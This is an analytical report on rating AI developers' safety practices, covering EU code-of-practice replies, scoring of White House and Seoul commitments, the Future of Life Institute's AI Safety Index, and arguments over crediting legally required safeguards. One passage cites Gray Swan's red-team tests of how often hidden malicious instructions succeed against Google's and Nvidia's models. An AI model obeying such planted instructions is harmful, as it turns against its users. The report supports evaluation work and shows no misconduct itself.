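According to ECO, the companies that received the European Commission's first safety questions have answered, and the AI Office was analysing the replies in early November. Mätzler explains that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The questions concern severe risks and show what the regulator wants to know, but the replies are confidential, so outsiders can't yet use them to judge how well any company tests. The requests about missing training summaries do not concern severe risks.

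The European Commission doesn't want to depend only on what providers tell it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays reporting by the German technology site Heise, says the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office asks experts for advice on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models. Both sources suggest that independent checking in the EU is still at an early stage.

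Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. If any of these leads to a published finding, that finding would be much stronger evidence than a signature on the code.

### The White House commitments

The most careful public check on voluntary promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored 16 companies on an older set of eight commitments, based on what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. Seven of them made the commitments in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

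The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each with wording taken directly from the text. For each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, they searched the company's own documents, with an AI search tool as a supplement, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored every combination separately and gave a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363 of the 480 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Even with fairly concrete indicators, the two scorers disagreed about a quarter of the time, which the team attributed largely to vague commitments and uneven documentation.

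| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. The researchers suspect that the first companies to sign already had practices closer to the commitments. A high score may therefore reflect what a company was doing before it promised anything.

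Results on severe risks were much worse than the averages suggest. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for all the risk areas named in the commitments, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and only they had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure fits the companies' individual scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google each met one, for a total of 8 points out of 48.

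The highest average score, 92% for watermarking and tracing the origin of content, is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and got the points for having nothing to mark. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. A rater can avoid this by marking such cases "not applicable" and leaving them out of the average.

A zero in this study doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe how they protect model weights. A point can also be easier to earn than it seems. Meta got one for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

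The scores are now two years old. The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The EU and California have since made several of them legal duties, including securing model weights and assessing severe risks. A rater who repeated the exercise in December 2026 would therefore have to distinguish keeping a promise from complying with the law, at least for the largest developers.

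### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because either the document is public or it isn't. By March 2025, the month after the deadline, METR (2025) counted twelve published frameworks, all from companies on the final list of 20 Seoul signatories:

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft), Nvidia |
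| Published something narrower (2) | IBM, which summarised its existing governance; Samsung, which covered AI on its devices |
| Published none (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (Z.ai) |

The last two rows come from METR's list of signatories. By this count, 60% of the signatories kept the promise or nearly did. The promise can't account for all of these cases, because three of the twelve frameworks existed before the summit.

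As of 3 June 2026, when it stopped collecting evidence, the Future of Life Institute had found no published framework at Z.ai, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Only Z.ai and Mistral had promised one, and they were about 16 months late by then. A rater working in December should check both companies' websites before repeating the finding, because a company that has published its framework since June has kept its promise, though very late.

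Mistral may have a framework that it hasn't published. It signed the whole EU code, so it has to give the AI Office a framework if it sells a systemic-risk model. Keeping that framework private would still break its Seoul promise to publish, but a rater couldn't conclude that Mistral has no plan for severe risks. Z.ai hasn't signed the code, but the institute credits it with some useful systems for responding to incidents and reducing the risks of internal use, so it has more in place than its missing framework suggests.

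To check whether a company followed its published safety framework, a rater needs the version in force when each model came out, and these documents change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. A rater who used the current text to judge a model launched in January 2026 would be applying a version that didn't exist at launch.

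### A scale for the evidence

Raters can make these differences visible by recording the strength of the evidence next to each score:

| Level | Evidence | Typical source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A duty or promise exists | The text of a law, or a list of signatories |
| 2 | The company says it complied, or completed an official procedure | A statement on its website, or a Chinese filing |
| 3 | The company published enough detail for outsiders to challenge | A framework together with a model's safety report |
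| 4 | An outsider or regulator checked part of the practice | A sample of downloaded files, or a regulator's published finding |
| 5 | Independent testers examined the practice itself and published the results | An outside evaluation with its methods and figures |

DeepSeek's labelling is at level 1 in the Future of Life Institute's index because the index uses the national standard as evidence. A rater could raise it to level 4 in an afternoon by downloading files and inspecting their metadata.

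OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex is at level 3. The company published its framework and its reasons for not applying the extra safeguards, and critics could dispute both. Nobody outside the company has publicly verified its judgement about the model's autonomy.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon's resistance to hidden malicious instructions is at level 5, because Gray Swan attacked the model itself and reported how often the attacks succeeded. This evidence covers only that safeguard and doesn't apply to the rest of Google's safety work.

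The level measures how much a rater knows about a practice, so a bad practice can still rate highly if it is well documented. Gray Swan's very poor result for Nvidia's Nemotron model is also at level 5. Evidence of failure belongs on the same scale. The missing frameworks at Z.ai and Mistral are at level 4 because two outside organisations looked for the documents and didn't find them. By contrast, most of Bonta's claims against OpenAI are still allegations that no court has tested.

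## How published ratings have treated legal duties

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives its reviewers a summary of the AI laws that companies face, but no rule for how much credit a legally required practice should earn. Each reviewer decides, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the published scores reflect credit for legal duties. Even the institute probably couldn't calculate the amount, because reviewers give one grade for each group of indicators.

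### How the index changed between editions

The Summer 2025 edition, the second of four, gave failing grades to Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek. It warned that self-governance is a less prominent norm in China but did not change either grade for that reason.

*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) is the 2 December 2025 press release for the next edition of the index, Winter 2025. For this edition, the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each part of the index. The institute reported that reviewers commended several practices that Chinese law requires. It named content labelling and incident reporting, and said such rules gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators.

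That edition also praised two Chinese companies for helping to write standards. Alibaba Cloud contributed to the binding standard on watermarking, and DeepSeek to standards on the risks of the most advanced models. This praise is better justified than praise for being subject to a standard, because companies choose whether to do this work.

The Summer 2026 edition kept the Chinese summaries and the references to the EU's code of practice. It also showed reviewers American legal duties next to the indicators, adding California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It quotes SB 315 as requiring large developers to commission an independent compliance audit every year.

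Its remarks on Chinese companies were much less favorable. It made the same comment about Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek: the company had no published safety framework, and its rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership".

On 24 August 2026, the Future of Life Institute's website listed the July 2026 edition of its index as the latest. The institute publishes the index twice a year, so a new edition may come out around December 2026. A rater should check for one before quoting the scores below.

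### How reviewers arrive at a grade

The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The grading works as follows:

1. The institute collects public evidence and survey answers, and arranges them by company and indicator in grading sheets. The sheets also contain the legal summaries.
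2. Seven outside experts each grade the domains that match their expertise. They give each company one letter per domain, and decide for themselves how much each indicator matters.
3. The institute converts the letters into numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averages the reviewers' grades for each domain.
4. It averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

The Future of Life Institute says the legal material is meant to help reviewers interpret the evidence and isn't an official rubric. The sheets do include grading scales. In risk assessment, for example, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations with independent review, and an F means there is no credible assessment. The scale includes no guidance on whether the grade should depend on a law having required the assessment.

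Two reviewers following the method could therefore disagree about a Chinese company's labelling, with one giving full credit because the law requires it and the other giving none for the same reason.

It is possible to work out how much legal duties might matter under an assumption the index doesn't make, that all indicators in a domain count equally. Chinese duties are clearest for watermarking and user privacy, which are two of the nine indicators on current harms, and for incident reporting, which is one of the ten on information sharing. Suppose a reviewer panel gave a company an A (4.0) instead of an F (0) on each of these:

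| Indicator | Calculation | Added to the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 4.0 ÷ 9 ÷ 6 | 0.07 |
| User privacy | 4.0 ÷ 9 ÷ 6 | 0.07 |
| Incident reporting | 4.0 ÷ 10 ÷ 6 | 0.07 |
| All three | | 0.21 |

That would be about a quarter of Z.ai's overall score of 0.88 and nearly half of DeepSeek's 0.47. On this assumption, the comment that a rating "largely" reflects Chinese regulation is more plausible for DeepSeek than for Z.ai. But the reviewers may have given these indicators much more weight or ignored them, so the calculation gives only a sense of scale.

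A single reviewer can also change how companies rank. If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises a company from D to C because of a legal duty, the domain score rises by 0.2 and the overall score by about 0.03, which is more than the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

Readers can't recover the credit from the published letters either. Z.ai's overall score would be 0.57 if its three Fs counted as zero and its other letters had their standard values. The actual score is higher because a domain average below 0.7 appears as an F even when some reviewers gave a better grade.

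### What reviewers said about Chinese companies and Mistral

The comment on the Chinese regulatory environment is ambiguous because it appears in a recommendation to publish a safety framework, so "rating" could mean the overall score or only the grade for safety frameworks. Either way, regulation can't explain the differences between the three companies, since all are subject to the same national rules. In safety frameworks, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, while DeepSeek received an F. The institute attributes the first two companies' slightly higher grades to their dedicated safety teams.

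The institute also told all three to move beyond "passive deference to regulation" and described relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of existential risk. Some of its own evidence on Z.ai doesn't fit this charge of passivity. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. No corporate leader at the other eight companies signed it. The institute also credits Z.ai with some proactive safety research in its products.

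Reviewers disagreed about what to do when they had little evidence. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that the companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Any credit for this was too small to raise the three companies' grades in that domain above an F.

Mistral scored 0.33 in the first edition that included it, the lowest of the nine companies. The institute called this a "European dissonance", given the EU's leading role in AI safety regulation. It criticised Mistral's leadership for repeatedly playing down the risks of advanced AI, and listed no progress highlights for the company. It didn't suggest that Mistral's rating reflected the European regulatory environment.

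Mistral's last place is weak evidence about whether European law works, because reviewers may never see any documents the company gives the AI Office. But missing documents can't explain all of Mistral's result. It also scored lowest among the eight companies with results on two Stanford safety benchmarks, which test how models respond to harmful requests. Its scores were 0.67 and 0.40 out of 1.

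### Why the falling scores don't measure credit for law

All three Chinese companies scored lower in Summer 2026 than in Winter 2025, and the Summer report was also more critical of their reliance on regulation. These changes do not by themselves show that reviewers had stopped crediting legal duties.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
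| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 (F) | |

(The Summer 2026 report calls OpenAI's 2.28 a C+ in one passage, but its scorecard gives a C, and so does Axios.)

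The American company xAI fell almost as far as DeepSeek, so a large drop doesn't need a Chinese explanation. Several other things also changed between the editions:

- **The panel.** Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left and Robert Trager joined, which reduced the panel from eight reviewers to seven. The other six stayed, but the institute doesn't publish who gave which grade.
- **The indicators.** The institute added two on current harms, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. A company's grade in that domain could therefore change even if its labelling and privacy practices didn't.
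- **The evidence.** The Winter edition stopped collecting evidence on 8 November 2025 and the Summer edition on 3 June 2026. By then, most companies had newer models.
- **The survey.** Meta answered in Summer 2026 but not in Winter 2025, while xAI did the reverse. Answering is itself an indicator, and the answers also supply evidence for others.

The grades by domain don't suggest a simple withdrawal of credit either:

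| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ to F | D to F | D to F |
| Current harms | D to C- | D+ to C- | D+ to D- |
| Safety frameworks | D-, unchanged | F to D- | F, unchanged |
| Existential safety | F, unchanged | F, unchanged | F, unchanged |
| Governance and accountability | D to F | D+ to D- | D to F |
| Information sharing | C- to D | D+ to D | C- to D- |

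Two of the clearest Chinese duties, on labelling and privacy, fall under the current harms domain. Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's grades in that domain rose, while DeepSeek's fell. Benchmark scores are a more likely explanation for these changes than the law. Alibaba Cloud's model had the highest score of the eight on one of the Stanford benchmarks (0.98), and Z.ai's had the highest on the other (0.94). DeepSeek's model scored 0.80 and 0.78. In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute had told Z.ai to improve substantially on safety benchmarks, so Z.ai's better grade may simply mean that its newer model behaved better.

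All three fell in risk assessment. According to the grading sheet given to reviewers for that category, no binding national rule in China covers the risks of the most advanced models, so there was little legal credit to withdraw.

The information sharing grades provide the strongest hint that a legal duty once helped a developer's rating. Neither DeepSeek nor Meta answered the Winter 2025 survey, but DeepSeek received a C- in this domain and Meta a D-. China's compulsory incident reporting may explain part of the gap. In Summer 2026, Meta received a D+ and DeepSeek a D-. But Meta had answered the survey by then, and reviewers had noticed a change in its attitude to risk, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of law.

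### Incident reporting in the grading sheets

The Summer 2026 edition presents similar legal duties quite differently from one company to another. Its indicator on serious incidents asks whether companies have committed to telling governments, other companies or the public about them. These are its entries on telling governments:

| Company | What the index records |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A procedure for reporting to authorities by the deadlines in Californian and EU law |
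| OpenAI | No written requirement to notify any outside body |
| Google DeepMind | An aim to inform governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety |
| Meta | Summaries for the authorities, where appropriate, of catastrophic risks from using its models internally |
| xAI and Mistral | No information found |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | A description of the Chinese reporting rules, in the same words for all three |

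The entries for the Chinese companies contain no procedure, report or statement from the companies. On the scale of evidence from the previous section, the entries are at level 1, which establishes only that a duty exists. They also include the caveat that the main rule isn't directly about catastrophic risks.

OpenAI also has a legal duty, because California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents. If the institute had treated OpenAI as it treated DeepSeek, OpenAI's entry would have described SB 53 instead of recording that the company had no policy. Mistral signed the code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting incidents involving systemic-risk models, so its entry could likewise have described the code.

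The institute prints the European and American rules at the top of the indicator, where reviewers can read them. But anyone who compares only the company entries will see a reporting system listed for DeepSeek and nothing for Mistral.

A legal duty can easily be mistaken for a voluntary promise. The index, for example, lists Meta's summaries of internal risks under "commitments", although SB 53 requires large developers to send such summaries to the state.

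Compliance documents also count as evidence of a company's own safety practice. Under safety frameworks, the institute assessed Anthropic on two documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework. The second explains how the company meets legal requirements and defines the risks it covers partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, essentially the same figures as in SB 53. A reviewer who rewarded Anthropic for stating a measurable limit could therefore be rewarding it for a number that California's legislature chose.

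Anthropic received a B- in this domain, the highest grade, with no comment that its rating reflected regulation. The higher grade is defensible because Anthropic wrote its own capability thresholds for four kinds of risk, while the three Chinese companies published no framework. But the index does not separate what Anthropic would have written anyway from what the law required it to write.

### How the index counts the EU code and the Chinese commitments

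The index lists the EU's code of practice as a voluntary commitment. Signing is voluntary, but the index describes a signature as demonstrating "voluntary compliance" with duties under the AI Act, and those duties bind non-signatories too. It calls the duties "forthcoming" when explaining why the indicator matters, although they took effect in August 2025 according to its own definition.

The index records the three Chinese companies as having "No public stance" on the code. In Winter 2025 the institute recommended that Meta sign the code and that the Chinese companies consider signing it, but the key recommendations in Summer 2026 no longer mention the code.

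A separate indicator marks DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud as "Not Signed" for the Seoul commitments, without mentioning that both signed the Chinese ones. The institute is more careful with a reporting scheme run by the G7, where it marks the Chinese companies as having made no submission but adds that they aren't based in a G7 country.

Five of the ten indicators on information sharing concern voluntary participation: the G7 scheme, the EU code, the Seoul commitments, the institute's own survey and the superintelligence statement. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba Cloud has a positive entry on any of them. Neither company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions given to a deployed model) or a detailed specification of how its models should behave. Across these seven indicators and the one on incidents, the only positive entry for either company is the description of Chinese reporting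 law, so a reviewer who gave no credit for legal duties would have had very little to reward.

The Chinese commitments do appear in the sheets on safety frameworks. The institute quotes them under several headings, in a shared entry for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and notes that they are "just for reference". It quotes the Seoul commitments in Mistral's entries with the same note.

The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers nevertheless raised the scores of the four companies without frameworks for signing relevant commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as generic. It doesn't say by how much, but DeepSeek and Mistral still received an F in this domain.

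A rater who reuses these sheets should correct two details. Z.ai signed both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments, but its entries on safety frameworks quote only the Chinese ones. The sheet on defining measurable thresholds quotes the Seoul text for Mistral but puts "Not Applicable" for Z.ai, which made the same promise.

The sheets also quote the July 2025 revision of the Chinese commitments, including a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields. Whether DeepSeek endorsed the revision is disputed, so a rater should check before crediting it with that promise.

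### Other ratings

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, ranks companies by their public safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. Because SaferAI scores the published document, a framework that California requires can presumably earn as many points as a voluntary one, unless SaferAI adjusts for legal duties. A framework that a company gives only to the EU's AI Office would earn nothing, even if it were better than a published one.

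The AI Safety Index is not independent of SaferAI's ratings. It uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and draws on SaferAI's evidence, although the institute's own reviewers do the grading. If both rate a company's framework highly, that is weaker evidence that the framework is good than agreement between two raters who gathered their evidence separately.

AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates what leading developers do to avert catastrophic risks. It was last updated on 15 September 2025, more than three months before SB 53 took effect, so its scores can't show how American companies responded to that law. It also covers fewer companies than the AI Safety Index. The institute that publishes the index uses AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research, but had to add work by companies the project doesn't cover.

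The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the simplest case in principle, because it scores only what companies disclose publicly. If one of its indicators covers training data, a summary required by the AI Act should count the same as a voluntary one. Test results that a Chinese developer submits confidentially to its regulator should not count. These are inferences from the index's purpose, so a rater should check its scoring guide for exceptions.

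| Rating | What it scores | Likely treatment of a legally required practice |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Practices, disclosures, commitments and benchmark results | Each reviewer decides |
| SaferAI | Public safety frameworks | Counts if it is in the published framework |
| AI Lab Watch | Work to avert catastrophic risks | Unclear |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Public disclosures | Counts if the company discloses it |

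Anyone combining these ratings should first compare their current company lists and scoring guides. Averaging the ratings would count a published framework several times, and a company missing from one list could end up with a higher or lower average for reasons unrelated to its safety practice.

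## Arguments for full, partial and no credit

The AI Safety Index lets each reviewer decide whether to give a legally required practice full, partial or no credit. A reviewer could also argue for giving it more credit than the same practice done voluntarily. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as whether laws last longer than promises, but mainly about what readers should learn from a score.

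### The case for full credit

The argument has two premises:

1. A safety rating should tell people how much protection they have.
2. A safeguard protects people equally well whatever the developer's reason for having it.

If both are true, a required safeguard should earn as much as a voluntary one. A label on a fake video helps the viewer whether DeepSeek added it under Chinese law or Google added it by choice. The current harms domain of the 2026 index already works this way, since the Future of Life Institute describes it as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes".

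The main objection to crediting developers for obeying the law is that the score then measures what their government requires. When China's labelling rules took effect, every developer that obeyed them would have gained the same point on the same day. That point wouldn't distinguish one compliant Chinese developer from another, and comparing a Chinese developer with an American one would partly mean comparing their governments.

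A defender of full credit can accept this. Someone choosing a chatbot gets protection from both the company and the state, and may not care how much comes from each. Laws also matter most for the companies that would otherwise do least. In its 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute observed that without a common regulatory minimum, a few motivated companies adopt stronger controls while others neglect basic safeguards. A measure of protection that ignored the law would miss the improvement at the less motivated companies.

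This reply works only if the rater has checked that the safeguard exists, and only for the users it reaches. The argument therefore supports full credit for a practice, but no credit for merely having a legal duty.

### The case for no credit

This argument starts from a different purpose:

1. A safety rating should help people predict what a developer will do where no law gives instructions.
2. Nearly every developer obeys a law with serious penalties, whether or not it cares about safety.

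If so, obeying the law reveals little about the developer and should earn nothing.

A safeguard can be much weaker evidence that a developer is careful when the law requires it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all developers are careful and half are careless. Without a law, 80% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones adopt the safeguard, so seeing it raises the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to 80%. If a law requires the safeguard, and 98% of careful developers and 90% of careless ones comply, seeing it raises the chance only to 52%.

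Breaking the law is much more informative than complying with it. With the same numbers, a developer that doesn't comply has only a 17% chance of being careful. So even a rater who gives no credit for compliance should deduct points for a proven breach.

The index reviewers accuse Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek of "complete passivity" in their strategy for existential risk. This is a version of the no-credit argument, and it is persuasive here because China has no binding rule on severe risks, so a company that waits for government instructions on them will do nothing. The charge is much weaker for labelling, where the government has given instructions and following them protects people.

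Critics of the no-credit rule can answer that companies under strict laws have less room to volunteer. The EU's AI Act leaves the developer of a systemic-risk model few kinds of safety practice to adopt by choice. In China, companies may also find it unwise to adopt stricter practices than the regulator requires. Singer writes that Chinese industry has more explicit ties to government than Western industry, and that its initiatives usually follow official priorities closely. That makes the worry plausible, but he doesn't describe any company that got into trouble for being stricter than the rules.

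When the law already covers a subject, companies may have little room for voluntary action, which is a good reason not to count a missing voluntary practice against them. This argument is weak for severe risks in China, where the law leaves almost everything to the developer's discretion. A developer that tested whether its models could help someone make biological weapons would be following the recommendations in TC260's own governance framework, not defying the authorities. Three Chinese companies have also signed the Seoul commitments.

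In Europe and California, a developer can still show its disposition through how thoroughly it does what the law requires.

### The case for partial credit

A rater who partly accepts both arguments may give partial credit. A required practice deserves some points because it protects people, but fewer than a voluntary one because it reveals less about the company.

Half a point may not suit any reader. Someone who wants to know whether DeepSeek's images carry labels should see full credit if they do, while someone who wants to know how DeepSeek will treat a danger that no law covers should see almost none. Readers also can't tell whether half a point means a thorough compulsory practice or a weak voluntary one.

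Partial credit is easier to defend if the rater ties the fraction to how often companies break the rule. Suppose enforcement is weak, and 95% of careful developers comply but only half of the careless ones do. Compliance then raises the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to about 66%. Obeying a badly enforced law is therefore stronger evidence that a company is careful than obeying a well-enforced one. But raters rarely know the compliance rate, and China's labelling rules are one example.

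### Whether laws last longer than promises

Some raters might give a legal duty more credit than a voluntary practice. They could argue that protection has to last as long as people use the model, and that a company can drop a promise on its own, while a government has to change a law in public. Two events in 2026 test the second claim.

The first is Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge. From September 2023, the company had said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that language after about 29 months. The company said that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive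 said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The pledge had been weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version broadened this to include cases where a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

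Anthropic still commits, whatever its competitors do, to its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, including filters, access controls and security measures. It also kept an annual outside review of whether it follows its main procedures, and it added a risk report every three to six months. But protecting its model weights against theft by governments is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but came to prefer honesty about constraints to a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

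Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but dropped a promise to make a very large sacrifice in the future. One case can't establish a pattern, but this one suggests that a rater should trust a working voluntary safeguard more than a pledge that nobody has yet had to honour.

The second event shows that governments can loosen laws too. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, meaning AI for sensitive uses such as recruitment.

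These events don't show that laws are as fragile as promises, because changing a law still takes legislation, and the EU left the duties on general-purpose models in place. The EU also postponed the high-risk duties before they started to apply, and Anthropic had never had to pause, so both events are weak evidence of how long a duty lasts once companies are complying with it.

A small bonus for a legal duty is reasonable in a rating meant to forecast protection over several years, but unnecessary in a rating of present safety. The bonus should apply only to duties already in force, and the rater should withdraw it if the legislature starts to consider a repeal.

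### Evidence from chemical plants and carbon reports

The American chemical industry gives some reason to doubt the no-credit argument's assumption that voluntary action reveals something good about a company. In 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care. The programme required every member to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. But members assessed themselves, no outsider had to check them, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

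King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production.

Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the programme. Members also improved more slowly than non-members in the simpler statistical models. When the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that there was no sign that membership made firms improve faster. Members may also have appeared to pollute more partly because they reported their emissions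 more carefully.

This result applies fairly well to signatures on the Seoul and Chinese commitments, which also have no penalties and no compulsory outside checks. A signature alone is weak evidence that a developer is safer than others. The result applies less well to voluntary practices that outsiders can test, such as watermarking. The kinds of companies that sign may also differ. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first companies to sign the White House commitments already had practices closer to what the commitments required, whereas dirtier chemical firms were more likely to join Responsible Care.

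King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a nuclear industry programme backed by a federal regulator. The nuclear association twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The EU's code of practice is closer to the nuclear programme than to Responsible Care, because the AI Office can enforce the legal duties on which the code is based.

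Responsible Care later became stricter. An industry representative said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that Responsible Care had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concluded that successful programmes rely on outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, and often on third-party checks.

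Britain's carbon reporting rules provide evidence on what a law adds when many companies already do what it requires. Since 2013, listed companies incorporated in the United Kingdom have had to disclose their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The rules didn't require them to cut emissions.

Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, compared 24 of these companies with about 100 listed companies in other EU countries from 2009 to 2018. They took emissions data from the EU carbon market's register, which uses outside verifiers and measured emissions the same way before and after the change. The British group's emissions fell by about 8% relative to the other group's, so a company that would otherwise have emitted 100,000 tonnes emitted about 92,000. Gross profit margins didn't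 change significantly.

More than two-thirds of the British companies were already reporting emissions voluntarily, and figures for individual sites were public. The rules mainly put the total in a document that investors read, but emissions still fell.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated a cut of about 16% from the same law, and Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2020) had estimated 14–18% in an earlier version of their paper. FMG's *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?* (2026), a review of the British evidence, finds the reductions convincing but says nobody yet knows what motivated them.

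The nearest AI equivalent is California's requirement that large developers publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. The British result suggests that such a law can change behaviour even at companies that already published something. But outsiders can verify carbon dioxide emissions and compare them from year to year, while a developer can make its framework longer without making any model safer. The result probably applies even less to Chinese filings, because a confidential assessment wouldn't create the public pressure that may have caused the British cuts.

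The British study measures a law's average effect on a group of companies, so it supports crediting required practices as protection. It can't show which of those companies cared most about the climate. Neither study compares a voluntary programme with a legal duty in the same industry, so a rater can't use them to calculate how much more credit one should get than the other.

### What each rule encourages

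Companies that care about their scores will adapt to the scoring rule. The effects below are inferences and are probably small compared with the cost of complying with a law or losing customers.

| Credit for required practices | Lobbying | Early adoption | Box-ticking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | No loss of points when a practice becomes law | Rewarded until the law makes everyone catch up | Minimum compliance earns everything |
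| Partial | Some loss of points when a practice becomes law | Rewarded, with a smaller advantage afterwards | Minimum compliance earns something |
| None | A reason to keep good practices voluntary | Rewarded, but the points disappear when the law arrives | Visible extras earn more than doing the required work well |
| More than for voluntary practices | A reason to support new laws | Less attractive, since waiting for the law pays better | Minimum compliance earns the most |

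The most worrying effect of the no-credit rule is on lobbying. Williams and Freund say that the laws in California, New York and the EU built on voluntary safety frameworks. Under a strict no-credit rule, Anthropic's point for publishing a framework would have disappeared on 1 January 2026, when California began to require publication, even though the company's conduct was no worse. A company that expected this would have a reason to oppose laws based on its own best practices. A rater can reduce the problem by recording when each company adopted a practice and letting those that acted before the law required it keep some credit.

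Scoring lobbying separately also helps. The AI Safety Index has an indicator for how companies engage with AI safety regulation, and in 2026 the Future of Life Institute told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their safety commitments. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic can't pause because its competitors won't, then by its own reasoning it should push harder for rules that bind everyone.

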